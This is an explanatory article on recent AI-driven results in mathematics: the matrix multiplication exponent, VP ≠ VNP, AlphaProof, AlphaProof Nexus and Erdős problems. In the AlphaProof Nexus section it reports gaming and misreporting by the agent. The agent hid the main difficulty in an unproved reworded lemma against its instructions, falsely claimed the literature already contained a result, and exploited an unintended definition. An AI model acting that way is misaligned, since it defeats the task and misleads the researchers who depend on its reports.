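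OpenAI's proof showed that such algorithms exist without constructing one. It relied on the asymptotic spectrum, a framework Strassen developed in the 1980s for comparing tensors by numerical measures. Within a month, others had explained and extended the proof. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka published an explanation with an explicit algorithm on 27 October (*Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*), and Pass's paper followed three days later. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) also describes work by Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, who extended the bound from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual arithmetic, including division. They also proved that this type of argument could not go below 9/4, which left open whether another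 method could.

### Why no algorithm can do better

OpenAI answered that question on 24 November with a 111-page proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Earlier lower bounds on the number of products, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5*n*², were only constant multiples of *n*², and a constant factor does not affect the exponent. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes that he had been prepared to suspect that 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it for a while, but had not considered that anyone might prove it.

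Maier outlines the proof, which assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin and derives a contradiction. The argument concerns tensor networks, which join small tensors into a larger calculation as wires join gates in a circuit. The networks in the proof test whether all the words in a list are different. One way to do this is to sort the list and compare neighbouring words.

A matrix multiplication algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to compress these networks repeatedly. But a separate theorem shows that the computation needed per bit of input must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the word length, even if a network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. Repeated compression would eventually violate this bound, so no such algorithm can exist.

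The number 9/4 comes from the geometry of the compression step. The proof assigns each tensor a value that behaves like a distance between the locations of its indices. A matrix product has three shared indices, which form a triangle. In the critical arrangement, three arms of equal length meet at a central point, and comparing the values gives a ratio of exactly 9/4.

The Lean version proves that the exponent is 9/4 over every field for algorithms that add, subtract and multiply. OpenAI's paper also allows division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this does not change the exponent over infinite fields. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof and ran two checkers on it. Both accepted it, with no missing steps and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

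The theorem has little bearing on 4×4 matrices. A scheme with *r* products has exponent log₄*r*, which cannot be less than 9/4, so *r* must be at least 4^2.25 ≈ 22.6, which means at least 23 products. Bläser's older lower bound for *n*×*n* matrices, 2.5*n*² − 3*n*, is already 28 when *n* = 4. The algorithms approach 9/4 only for enormous matrices, so they do not provide a 4×4 scheme with 23 products, or even one with 47.

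### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November, the day before OpenAI settled the exponent, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of another conjecture about how much arithmetic a computation requires. The conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which have similar formulas. For the 2×2 matrix above, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of all the products that use one entry from each row and each column, but in the determinant half of the products have a minus sign.

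The signs make the determinant much easier to calculate. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, computes it in about *n*³ steps, whereas the best known circuits for the permanent have size about 2^*n*. The permanent can be used for counting. For example, if each entry is 1 when a particular worker can do a particular job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

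Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the difference is unavoidable. His conjecture concerns algebraic circuits, which start with variables and constants, add and multiply them, and can reuse intermediate results. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) defines the two classes. VP contains the families of polynomials whose number of variables, degree and circuit size all grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The determinant is in VP and the permanent is in VNP. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because there it equals the determinant.

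Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent must have size at least 2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *k*. With *k* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the bound equals *n*³ when *n* is 2^27 and *n*^10 when *n* is 2^1,000. It eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n* but remains far below 2^*n*. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with log *n* raised to the power 5/4 instead of 4/3.

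The result also settles a question about writing permanents as determinants. For a 2×2 matrix, changing the sign of *b* gives a matrix whose determinant is the permanent of the original. The permanent of a larger *n*×*n* matrix can be written as the determinant of a bigger matrix, but by the theorem, the bigger matrix's size must grow faster than any fixed power of *n*.

#### How the proofs work

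In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes both proofs as a difficult compression step followed by diagonalization. Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from every item on a list, as Georg Cantor did to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. According to Fortnow, Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases, then settles one with an argument about rank and the other by diagonalization.

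Neither proof follows Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and representation theory. Aaronson thinks diagonalization allowed the proofs to avoid the natural proofs barrier, a known obstacle to many lower-bound arguments. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and about 73,000 lines of Lean code. The companies released their proofs about four hours apart. The proofs share some ideas but differ at important steps, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

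#### What the results mean for P versus NP

The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. VP ≠ VNP is its algebraic counterpart, and Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". He did not think it brought P versus NP within reach, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than logic circuits. For example, a fast randomized test can tell whether a circuit in VP computes a nonzero polynomial. The corresponding question is NP-complete even for very shallow logic circuits, meaning it is as hard as any problem in NP.

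After the matrix multiplication proof appeared, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. He had expected any lower bound on ω above 2 to be nearly as hard to prove. He raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only slightly, from 95% to 96%.

Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that the matrix multiplication paper's theorem about lists of distinct words also implies that ordinary logic circuits for the same task must grow faster than the length of the input. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only linear (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*). Go Check Yourself proved the step from tensor networks to circuits in Lean. The new bound is only *n* times a small power of log *n*, far short of what a proof of P ≠ NP would require, but it partly answers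 Fortnow's objection that the new methods apply only to algebraic circuits. Zamir suggested, as an illustration, that a chance of 1% might now be 5%.

Faisal reports that OpenAI had not highlighted this consequence, although Go Check Yourself found the translation to logic circuits in the paper's text. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers did not yet understand how the model arrived at the bound.

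### The criteria applied to matrix multiplication and VP ≠ VNP

AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme was a new construction, found by a familiar kind of numerical search. The evidence that people could not have found it themselves is moderate. They had known since 1969 that 49 products were enough and had not found a recursive scheme with 48, but it's unclear how much computing power they had devoted to that case. The scheme has limited significance because much better exponents were already known. The August improvement to the exponent is weaker on all three criteria, since AlphaEvolve helped solve an optimization problem that people had already formulated, and the answer changed only in the fourth decimal place.

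The exact exponent is a much stronger case. It meets all three criteria and is a discovery leap. The proofs use Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, but filling the gap between polynomial products and deriving a lower bound from lists of words go well beyond a routine combination of known tools. Specialists had worked on the upper bound for more than 50 years but had lowered it by less than 0.005 since 1987, and they had no lower bound on the exponent above the obvious one. Several people rewrote the October argument within weeks, so they could follow the idea once they had it, but this doesn't show that they were close to finding it. Others are already building on both halves of the result.

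VP ≠ VNP meets the first two criteria for similar reasons. Diagonalization is an old technique, but nobody had managed to apply it to this problem, and a long research programme with the same goal had not succeeded. 张 reports that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Experts clearly value the theorem, so it meets half of the significance criterion. It was released less than two weeks ago, so it is too early to know how much others will build on it.

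## AlphaProof: learning to prove theorems in Lean

AlphaTensor turned the search for matrix multiplication schemes into a game. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July of that year, does the same for proofs in Lean. Its network learns from the proofs it finds, as AlphaZero's learned from its own games, whereas the language models in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't change during a search. AlphaProof's first public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2026 Google DeepMind made it part of a larger system, AlphaProof Nexus, which proved theorems that nobody had proved before.

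### Proving as a game

A position in this game consists of the facts established so far in a proof and the goals that remain. A move is a Lean tactic, written as text. Lean either rejects the tactic or applies it and returns the new position. The attempt ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the task is to prove that some prime number is larger than *n*. A good first move is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1. After another tactic supplies *p* as the answer, two goals remain: to prove that *p* is prime and that it is larger than *n*. The second is true because every number from 2 to *n* divides *n*!, so dividing *n*! + 1 by any of them leaves a remainder of 1.

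Hubert and colleagues gave every tactic a reward of −1, so a shorter proof earns a higher total. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the longest branch counts toward the total. Splitting a ten-step argument into two parts of five steps therefore gives −5, while splitting it into parts of one and nine steps gives −9. This encourages the system to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

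### The network and the search

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. Given a position in a proof, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search builds a tree of positions, starting from the theorem. It repeatedly follows a path to an unexplored position, tries the network's suggestions there in Lean, and uses the network's estimate to update its ratings of the tactics that led there.

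At each position along the path, the search picks the tactic with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × π × √*N* / (*n* + 1).

*Q* is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and π is based on the probability the network gives the tactic. *N* counts the choices the search has made at this position, *n* counts how often it chose this tactic, and *c* sets how much it explores. If *N* is 100 and π is 0.1, the second term equals *c* for an untried tactic and a tenth of that after nine tries. The search therefore tries many tactics at first and returns mainly to those that seem to leave fewer steps in the proof.

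AlphaZero's search used a similar formula, but proofs required some changes. A tactic can leave several goals, all of which need a proof, so the search starts with the one that looks hardest, because proving the others is wasted effort if that one can't be proved. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network proposes a few at a time and adds more at positions the search visits often. Since there is no opponent, AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier position.

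### Training on 80 million problems

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics. It then learned Lean's syntax and common proof methods by training on about 300,000 examples of positions and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib.

A prover needs a large supply of new theorems to train on, and people had formalized far too few. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. During the project, it turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, including several versions of each problem. On 50 representative olympiad problems, its first translation was correct 60% of the time.

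Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise proving or disproving a statement that differed from the original problem. During reinforcement learning, the system picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The network trained only on tactics from attempts that Lean accepted. The system favoured statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and allowed a longer search after each failure. This way of choosing problems took the place of AlphaZero's improving opponent.

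This stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips running for 20 days. Producing the formal statements took another 100,000 TPU-days. By the end of the stage, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 steps of search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps.

### Learning from variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train after it has seen the question, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. A Gemini model, guided by 791 examples, writes variants of the target theorem: special cases, generalizations, possible intermediate steps and similar statements about other objects. A simpler program systematically changes the theorem's assumptions and conclusion. The most promising variants become starting points for more, and after up to 15 rounds there are hundreds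 of thousands of variants.

A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the target together, using the same loop as in its main training. The easier variants give it successes to learn from before it has solved the target. Hubert and colleagues compare this with the mathematician George Pólya's advice to approach a hard problem through related, simpler ones.

| Average computing per problem | Past olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
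|---|---|---|
| Search only, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The olympiad set contains 258 problems, none in geometry. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. Training on variants helps, but the result in the last row took 1,000 times as much computing as the one in the second. Results also varied widely by subject. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

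### How much comes from AlphaZero

AlphaProof keeps AlphaZero's loop of search and training, with Lean in place of the rules of the game. Unlike AlphaZero, it was first trained on a large body of human writing. Even during reinforcement learning, a tenth of each training batch came from human proofs in Mathlib, and nearly all the practice problems originated with people. Its use of human data makes AlphaProof closer to AlphaGo. Hubert and colleagues removed Lean code from the general training text and filtered the practice set to exclude documents too similar to the test problems, so AlphaProof had no formal solutions to copy.

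AlphaProof also works with a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones, as Hubert and colleagues note.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed AlphaProof's settings before the organizers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated five of them into Lean by hand. The judges, mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, had indicated that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them.

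That human help probably mattered less than it might seem, because in a separate experiment the automatic translator correctly formalized problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved. Even the experts failed to formalize problem 5, in combinatorics, on the first day.

Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, and the Lean theorem has to include the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers for each such problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

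AlphaProof then proved all three theorems, after training for two to three days on variants of each one. Contestants have four and a half hours for each set of three problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

Google DeepMind gave problem 4 to a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Mathlib lacked much of the geometry needed even to state it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem by combining a language model, which suggests points and lines to add to a diagram, with a program that works out their consequences. Gowers and Myers gave AlphaProof's three proofs full marks, and the two systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

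### Problem 6

Only five contestants solved problem 6. It concerns functions *f* that turn rational numbers into rational numbers. For every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations must hold:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y*  or  *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

The problem is to find the maximum number of different values that *g*(*r*) = *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for a single function *f*, and the answer is two.

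The function *f*(*x*) = 2⌈*x*⌉ − *x*, where ⌈*x*⌉ is *x* rounded up to a whole number, shows that two values are possible. Here *f*(½) = 3/2 and *f*(−½) = ½, so *g*(½) = 2. More generally, *g* is 2 for every fraction and 0 for every whole number. The first equation holds if rounding up changes *x* by at least as much as *y*, and otherwise the second does.

The harder part is to prove that no function gives a third value. One way to do it is as follows:

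1. Setting *y* = *x* gives *f*(*x* + *f*(*x*)) = *x* + *f*(*x*). If *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), combining this with either of the original equations gives *a* = *b*, so *f* never repeats a value. Setting *x* = 0 gives *f*(*f*(0)) = *f*(0), and therefore *f*(0) = 0.
2. Setting *y* = −*f*(*x*) makes one side of each equation zero. Both then lead to *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = −*x*.
3. Replacing *y* with −*f*(*y*) and using step 2 shows that *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) equals either *f*(*x* − *y*) or −*f*(*y* − *x*). Replacing *x* with *x* + *y* turns this into a statement about sums: *f*(*x* + *y*) − *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) is either 0 or −*g*(*x*). Since *x* and *y* can change places, it is also either 0 or −*g*(*y*).
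4. Suppose *g*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) are different and neither is 0. By step 3, *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Now apply step 3 to *a* + *b* and −*b*, which add up to *a*. The expression *f*(*a*) − *f*(*a* + *b*) − *f*(−*b*) equals −*g*(*b*), which is not 0, so it must equal −*g*(*a* + *b*). Therefore *g*(*a* + *b*) = *g*(*b*). Using −*a* instead gives *g*(*a* + *b*) = *g*(*a*), which is a contradiction.

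So *g* takes at most one nonzero value. Each step uses only school algebra, and the difficulty is finding useful substitutions.

### The olympiads of 2025 and 2026

A year later, in 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard without Lean, using models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that each scored 35 points. Formal systems also improved. Aristotle reached the same standard using Lean, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition.

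In July 2026 the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) announced the first perfect score by an AI model at the olympiad. The Bahraini newspaper البلاد reported in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يتفوق في أولمبياد الرياضيات الدولي لأول مرة* (2026) that Huawei had also announced full marks for its model.

Even a perfect olympiad score cannot meet the novelty criterion, because the problem setters already have solutions. A system may find a different proof, but only of a known theorem. The organizers also choose problems that talented teenagers can solve in a few hours with known methods.

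The olympiad is still useful evidence of what a system can do. Its problems are new, so a system frozen beforehand cannot have memorized the answers, and human scores show how hard each problem is. AlphaProof showed that a machine could find long, correct proofs for unfamiliar problems that nearly all of the strongest young competitors failed to solve. The olympiad did not test whether it could do so when nobody knew the answer, or even whether a short proof existed.

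### AlphaProof Nexus

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues described that test in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026). Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts with a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. Markers show which parts of the file the system may edit. If the question is whether a conjecture is true, the answer can be one of the editable parts, so the system may either prove or disprove the conjecture.

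The simplest version, the basic agent, runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro independently. Each copy edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If a copy stops before finishing the proof, it leaves notes in the file about what it learned, and a new session continues from there. When one copy succeeds, the others stop. A separate program checks that the finished proof still proves the original theorem and adds no axioms.

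The full-featured agent can also send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. AlphaProof runs here as a quick search, without training on variants. The agent's other addition is a shared database of unfinished proofs, modelled on AlphaEvolve's database of programs.

Evolutionary search needs graded scores for half-finished proofs, so Tsoukalas and colleagues used a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to rank them seven at a time. The rankings were based on whether the strategy was plausible and whether the gaps were routine or hid the main difficulty. The system combined these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and returned most often to highly rated proofs while still trying some it had seldom visited.

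#### Two proofs

Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. Let *A* be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let *B* be the set of those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, for every *N*.

The agent decided the answer was no and outlined a proof with four lemmas. AlphaProof proved three but failed on the last, which contained most of the difficulty. The agent then broke that lemma into smaller claims about powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 243 and 256. After several more rounds of editing, AlphaProof proved the rest.

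The argument depends on these near-coincidences. Both numbers can be split at such a power, *M*, into lower and higher digits. The lower digits contribute at most about *M*/2 for a number in *A* and at most about *M*/3 for a number in *B*. Together they reach only about five-sixths of the way from one multiple of *M* to the next, so some numbers in between are missing. The higher digits form a smaller sum of the same kind, to which the same reasoning applies. Close pairs of powers keep occurring, and each one lowers the share of numbers covered by at least 1%, so at suitable points the share falls as close to zero as desired.

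The proof for problem 138 is even shorter. The van der Waerden number *W*(*k*) is the smallest *N* for which every colouring of the numbers 1 to *N* in red and blue contains *k* equally spaced numbers of one colour. For example, *W*(3) = 9, because the pattern red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue avoids three equally spaced numbers of one colour, but no pattern of length nine does. A version of the problem was to determine whether the gap between *W*(*k*) and *W*(*k* + 1) grows without limit.

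AlphaProof Nexus proved that the gap is always at least *k*. The proof starts with a red and blue colouring of the first *W*(*k*) − 1 numbers that has no *k* equally spaced numbers of one colour. It then adds *k* more numbers one at a time, colouring each one blue if red would complete a set of *k* + 1 equally spaced red numbers, and red otherwise.

This fails only if some new number *n* would complete both a red sequence and a blue one. Each of those sequences must already include one of the added numbers, so their spacings, *r* and *b*, are both less than *k*. The number *n* − *rb* lies *b* steps back along the red sequence, so it is red, and *r* steps back along the blue sequence, so it is blue. That is impossible, so the colouring can always continue. The guaranteed gap is small, since *W*(4) is 35 and the argument gives only 12, but it answers the question.

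#### Results on Erdős problems and integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent on all 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems available in a public collection in early February 2026. It proved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, not counting the money spent on the 344 it did not solve. The nine come from only seven numbered problems. Two are variants of the main question, and Erdős did not pose one of those variants. One part of problem 12 follows from the other.

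The system also exposed errors in the statements. For two problems, it first found proofs that relied on an unintended meaning of "density". Tsoukalas and colleagues corrected the definitions, and the system then solved the intended versions.

The agent's failures followed two patterns. Often it put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that reworded the theorem slightly, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it omitted the proof of a lemma, claiming that the literature already contained the result when it did not. A reader might have missed that in an ordinary paper, but Lean does not accept a file with a missing proof.

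A second experiment used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number sequences and conjectures about them. From 2,649 open conjectures, Gemini chose and formalized 500 that seemed interesting and suitable, avoiding famous ones. For each of the 492 that remained after a Lean update, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition gave the sequence's correct opening terms. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved. One of these gives an accurate estimate of how many subsets of the numbers 1 to *n* have a whole-number average. Tsoukalas and colleagues think that few people had worked on that conjecture and much of the work had gone into guessing the formula.

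Some results from collaborations with researchers were more substantial. The agent settled a case of a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. In optimization, it proved that a standard method converges faster than previously shown. The researchers let it edit the method's step sizes along with the proof, and it found new ones for which the faster convergence holds.

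#### Which parts mattered

After the main experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran simpler versions of the system on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic agent, which had no AlphaProof and no database, solved all nine. It was about twice as cost-efficient as the full-featured agent on most of them, but the full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138. The test used only problems that the full-featured agent had already solved, so it cannot show whether the basic agent would have solved others.

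AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 TPU-hours for each. The basic agent also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models. The strength of the general language model therefore mattered more than the specialized prover, which suggests that progress since 2024 came mainly from better language models and less from AlphaZero's method. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the elaborate design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they planned the study, but the models improved in the meantime.

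*OEIS Open* (2026) later used much simpler agents on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture for the full set. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested a prover called h1 on six of the nine Erdős statements. It proved five, but every attempt at problem 125 ran into Lean's time limits. The original proofs were already public by then, so h1's proofs are weaker evidence of discovery than the originals.

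### The criteria applied to AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus

AlphaProof's olympiad proofs fail the novelty criterion because olympiad problems are set with known solutions, and they do little better on the other two criteria. Five teenagers solved problem 6 within the time limit, so it was within human reach, and its value is as a test of the people who attempt it. The method was a real advance in machine reasoning, but the olympiad results are not a discovery leap.

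AlphaProof Nexus proved new theorems, mostly by recombining known tools. In some cases, existing papers were already very close to the result. After the agent solved problem 846, people pointed out that the result also followed from an argument by Christian Reiher, Vojtěch Rödl and Marcelo Sales, and an internal OpenAI model had found it independently. Problem 12 had been open for 56 years, and several papers had given partial results, but a small change to the construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered both questions the agent solved.

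These connections also weaken the case that the proofs were beyond human reach. It is some evidence for that case that the problems had been open for a long time, and capable people had failed to solve problem 12, but a solution turned out to be close. The proof for problem 138 takes two paragraphs and needs no specialized knowledge. Someone might well have found it with a few weeks' work, and nobody knows how many people had tried.

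The results vary in significance. The mathematician Sutherland told Scientific American, in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, that Erdős problems are mostly individual questions in a category of their own, and most of the nine would probably fall in Epoch AI's lowest tier. The algebraic geometry result is stronger because specialists had identified it as the main remaining case of a larger question. Other researchers have already extended the optimization result, and Thomas Bloom noticed that the argument for problem 138 also works when the red and blue sequences have different lengths. Even so, AlphaProof Nexus's theorems together are not a discovery leap, because too few of them were clearly beyond what people could have done.

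## Language models on Erdős problems: from found papers to new proofs

AlphaProof Nexus attempted only those Erdős problems that someone had already stated in Lean. Most other AI work on Erdős problems began with a chatbot and a problem in plain English, and hobbyists did much of it. The first successes to attract wide attention, in October 2025, turned out to be solutions that mathematicians had already published. By April 2026, a model had proved a conjecture that specialists had tried and failed to prove.

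### Bloom's website and the meaning of "open"

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with cash prizes of $10 to thousands of dollars. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In 2023 he put a couple of hundred on a website, erdosproblems.com. By August 2025 it had nearly 1,000, and he added a comments section where professionals and amateurs began to work together. A year later the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones.

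"Open" is a weaker label on Bloom's Erdős problems website than it usually is in mathematics. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, quote a rough definition: at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. A solution may still have been published. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, but its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Erdős also worded some problems ambiguously or incorrectly, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version.

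The problems vary widely in difficulty. Problem 397 is a variant of a question from a 2012 test used to select China's olympiad team, while the unit distance problem had been open since 1946 and was one of Erdős's best known. Bloom hoped that modern methods would resolve the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

### The ten "solutions" of October 2025

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 on the Erdős problems website looked too straightforward to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

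Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, which many readers took to mean new proofs. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented the result. He had listed the problems as open only because he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was still useful because the mathematical literature is hard to search.

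Sawhney also worked with GPT-5 on problem 848, which really was open. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it. The problem asks how large a set of numbers up to *N* can be if *ab* + 1 is not square-free for any members *a* and *b*. The numbers 7, 32, 57 and so on, increasing by 25, form one such set, because *ab* + 1 is always a multiple of 25.

According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney's prompt set out an approach based on comments that three people had left on the website. GPT-5 made many errors, but its main idea was sound, and people quickly turned it into a complete proof. The paper describes the model's contribution as a key step between earlier and later human work.

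### Tao's list

After October, claims about AI and Erdős problems multiplied, and Terence Tao started a public list to track them. The list sorts results by how much people contributed and whether similar work already existed.

| Kind of result | Cases |
|---|---|
| New proof: the model did most of the work, and nobody has found a comparable earlier result | 1196 |
| Proof later found in the literature: the model produced an argument, and someone then found earlier work | 281, 333 |
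| Literature search: the model found a published solution | 339 and the nine others from October 2025 |
| Joint work: people made a significant contribution | 848 |

A result can move from one category to another. Feng and colleagues list problem 281 both among the problems that AI solved on its own and among those whose solutions proved redundant, because the earlier work was found only after the announcement.

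*From Solvers to Research* summarizes the list as of July 2026. Joint work was the largest group, with at least 116 entries. People had contributed little to at least 118 others. For about half of those, someone knew of comparable work beforehand or found it afterwards.

### The hobbyists' method

Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had studied some mathematics before leaving college, met in 2025 on a Discord server about AI. In December they began giving batches of Erdős problems to ChatGPT. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier.

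Price then gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until an argument seemed to hold up. For some problems, the pair also used Aristotle to produce a formal proof in Lean. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final proofs, so Barreto helps him find mathematicians who will read them.

Finding such readers is the hardest part of the method to scale up. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training increasingly post 100-to-200-page papers, written and checked by AI, that nobody will ever read.

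#### Problem 333

On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced what he and Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. The problem, number 333, concerns sums of sets of integers. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered it in a 1977 paper. Repeated checks by a chatbot can find errors in an argument but don't establish that the result is new. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked the website's members to search the literature more carefully.

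#### Problem 728

By 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle had solved problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. The problem asks how large *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* and *b* both well below *n*. GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument, and Aristotle produced the Lean proof. The argument shows that, for any positive constant *c*, *a* + *b* − *n* can be about *c* log *n* for infinitely many *n*.

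The proof sets *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*, which makes the gap equal to *k*. It must then show that the binomial coefficient C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where C(*r*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *r*. Checking each prime separately is enough.

The proof uses Ernst Kummer's theorem that a prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) as many times as there are carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and 11 + 11 = 110 has two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 twice. The proof therefore needs a number *m* that gives many carries for every small prime, with none of the next *k* numbers divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. A counting argument shows that few numbers between *M* and 2*M* fail either test, so at least one passes both for all the small primes.

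Carl Pomerance had already used carries in this way to study the divisors of C(2*m*, *m*). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* notes that the new proof differs in handling a value of *k* that grows with *n* and a more complicated divisor. After seeing the proof, Pomerance extended his own method and obtained similar results. Barreto stresses that the solutions to #728 and two related problems closely follow earlier human arguments.

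After the model had finished, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the proof, another user searched the literature, and Tao suggested further ideas and pointed out that the method could give much larger gaps. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then turned the Lean code into a readable paper.

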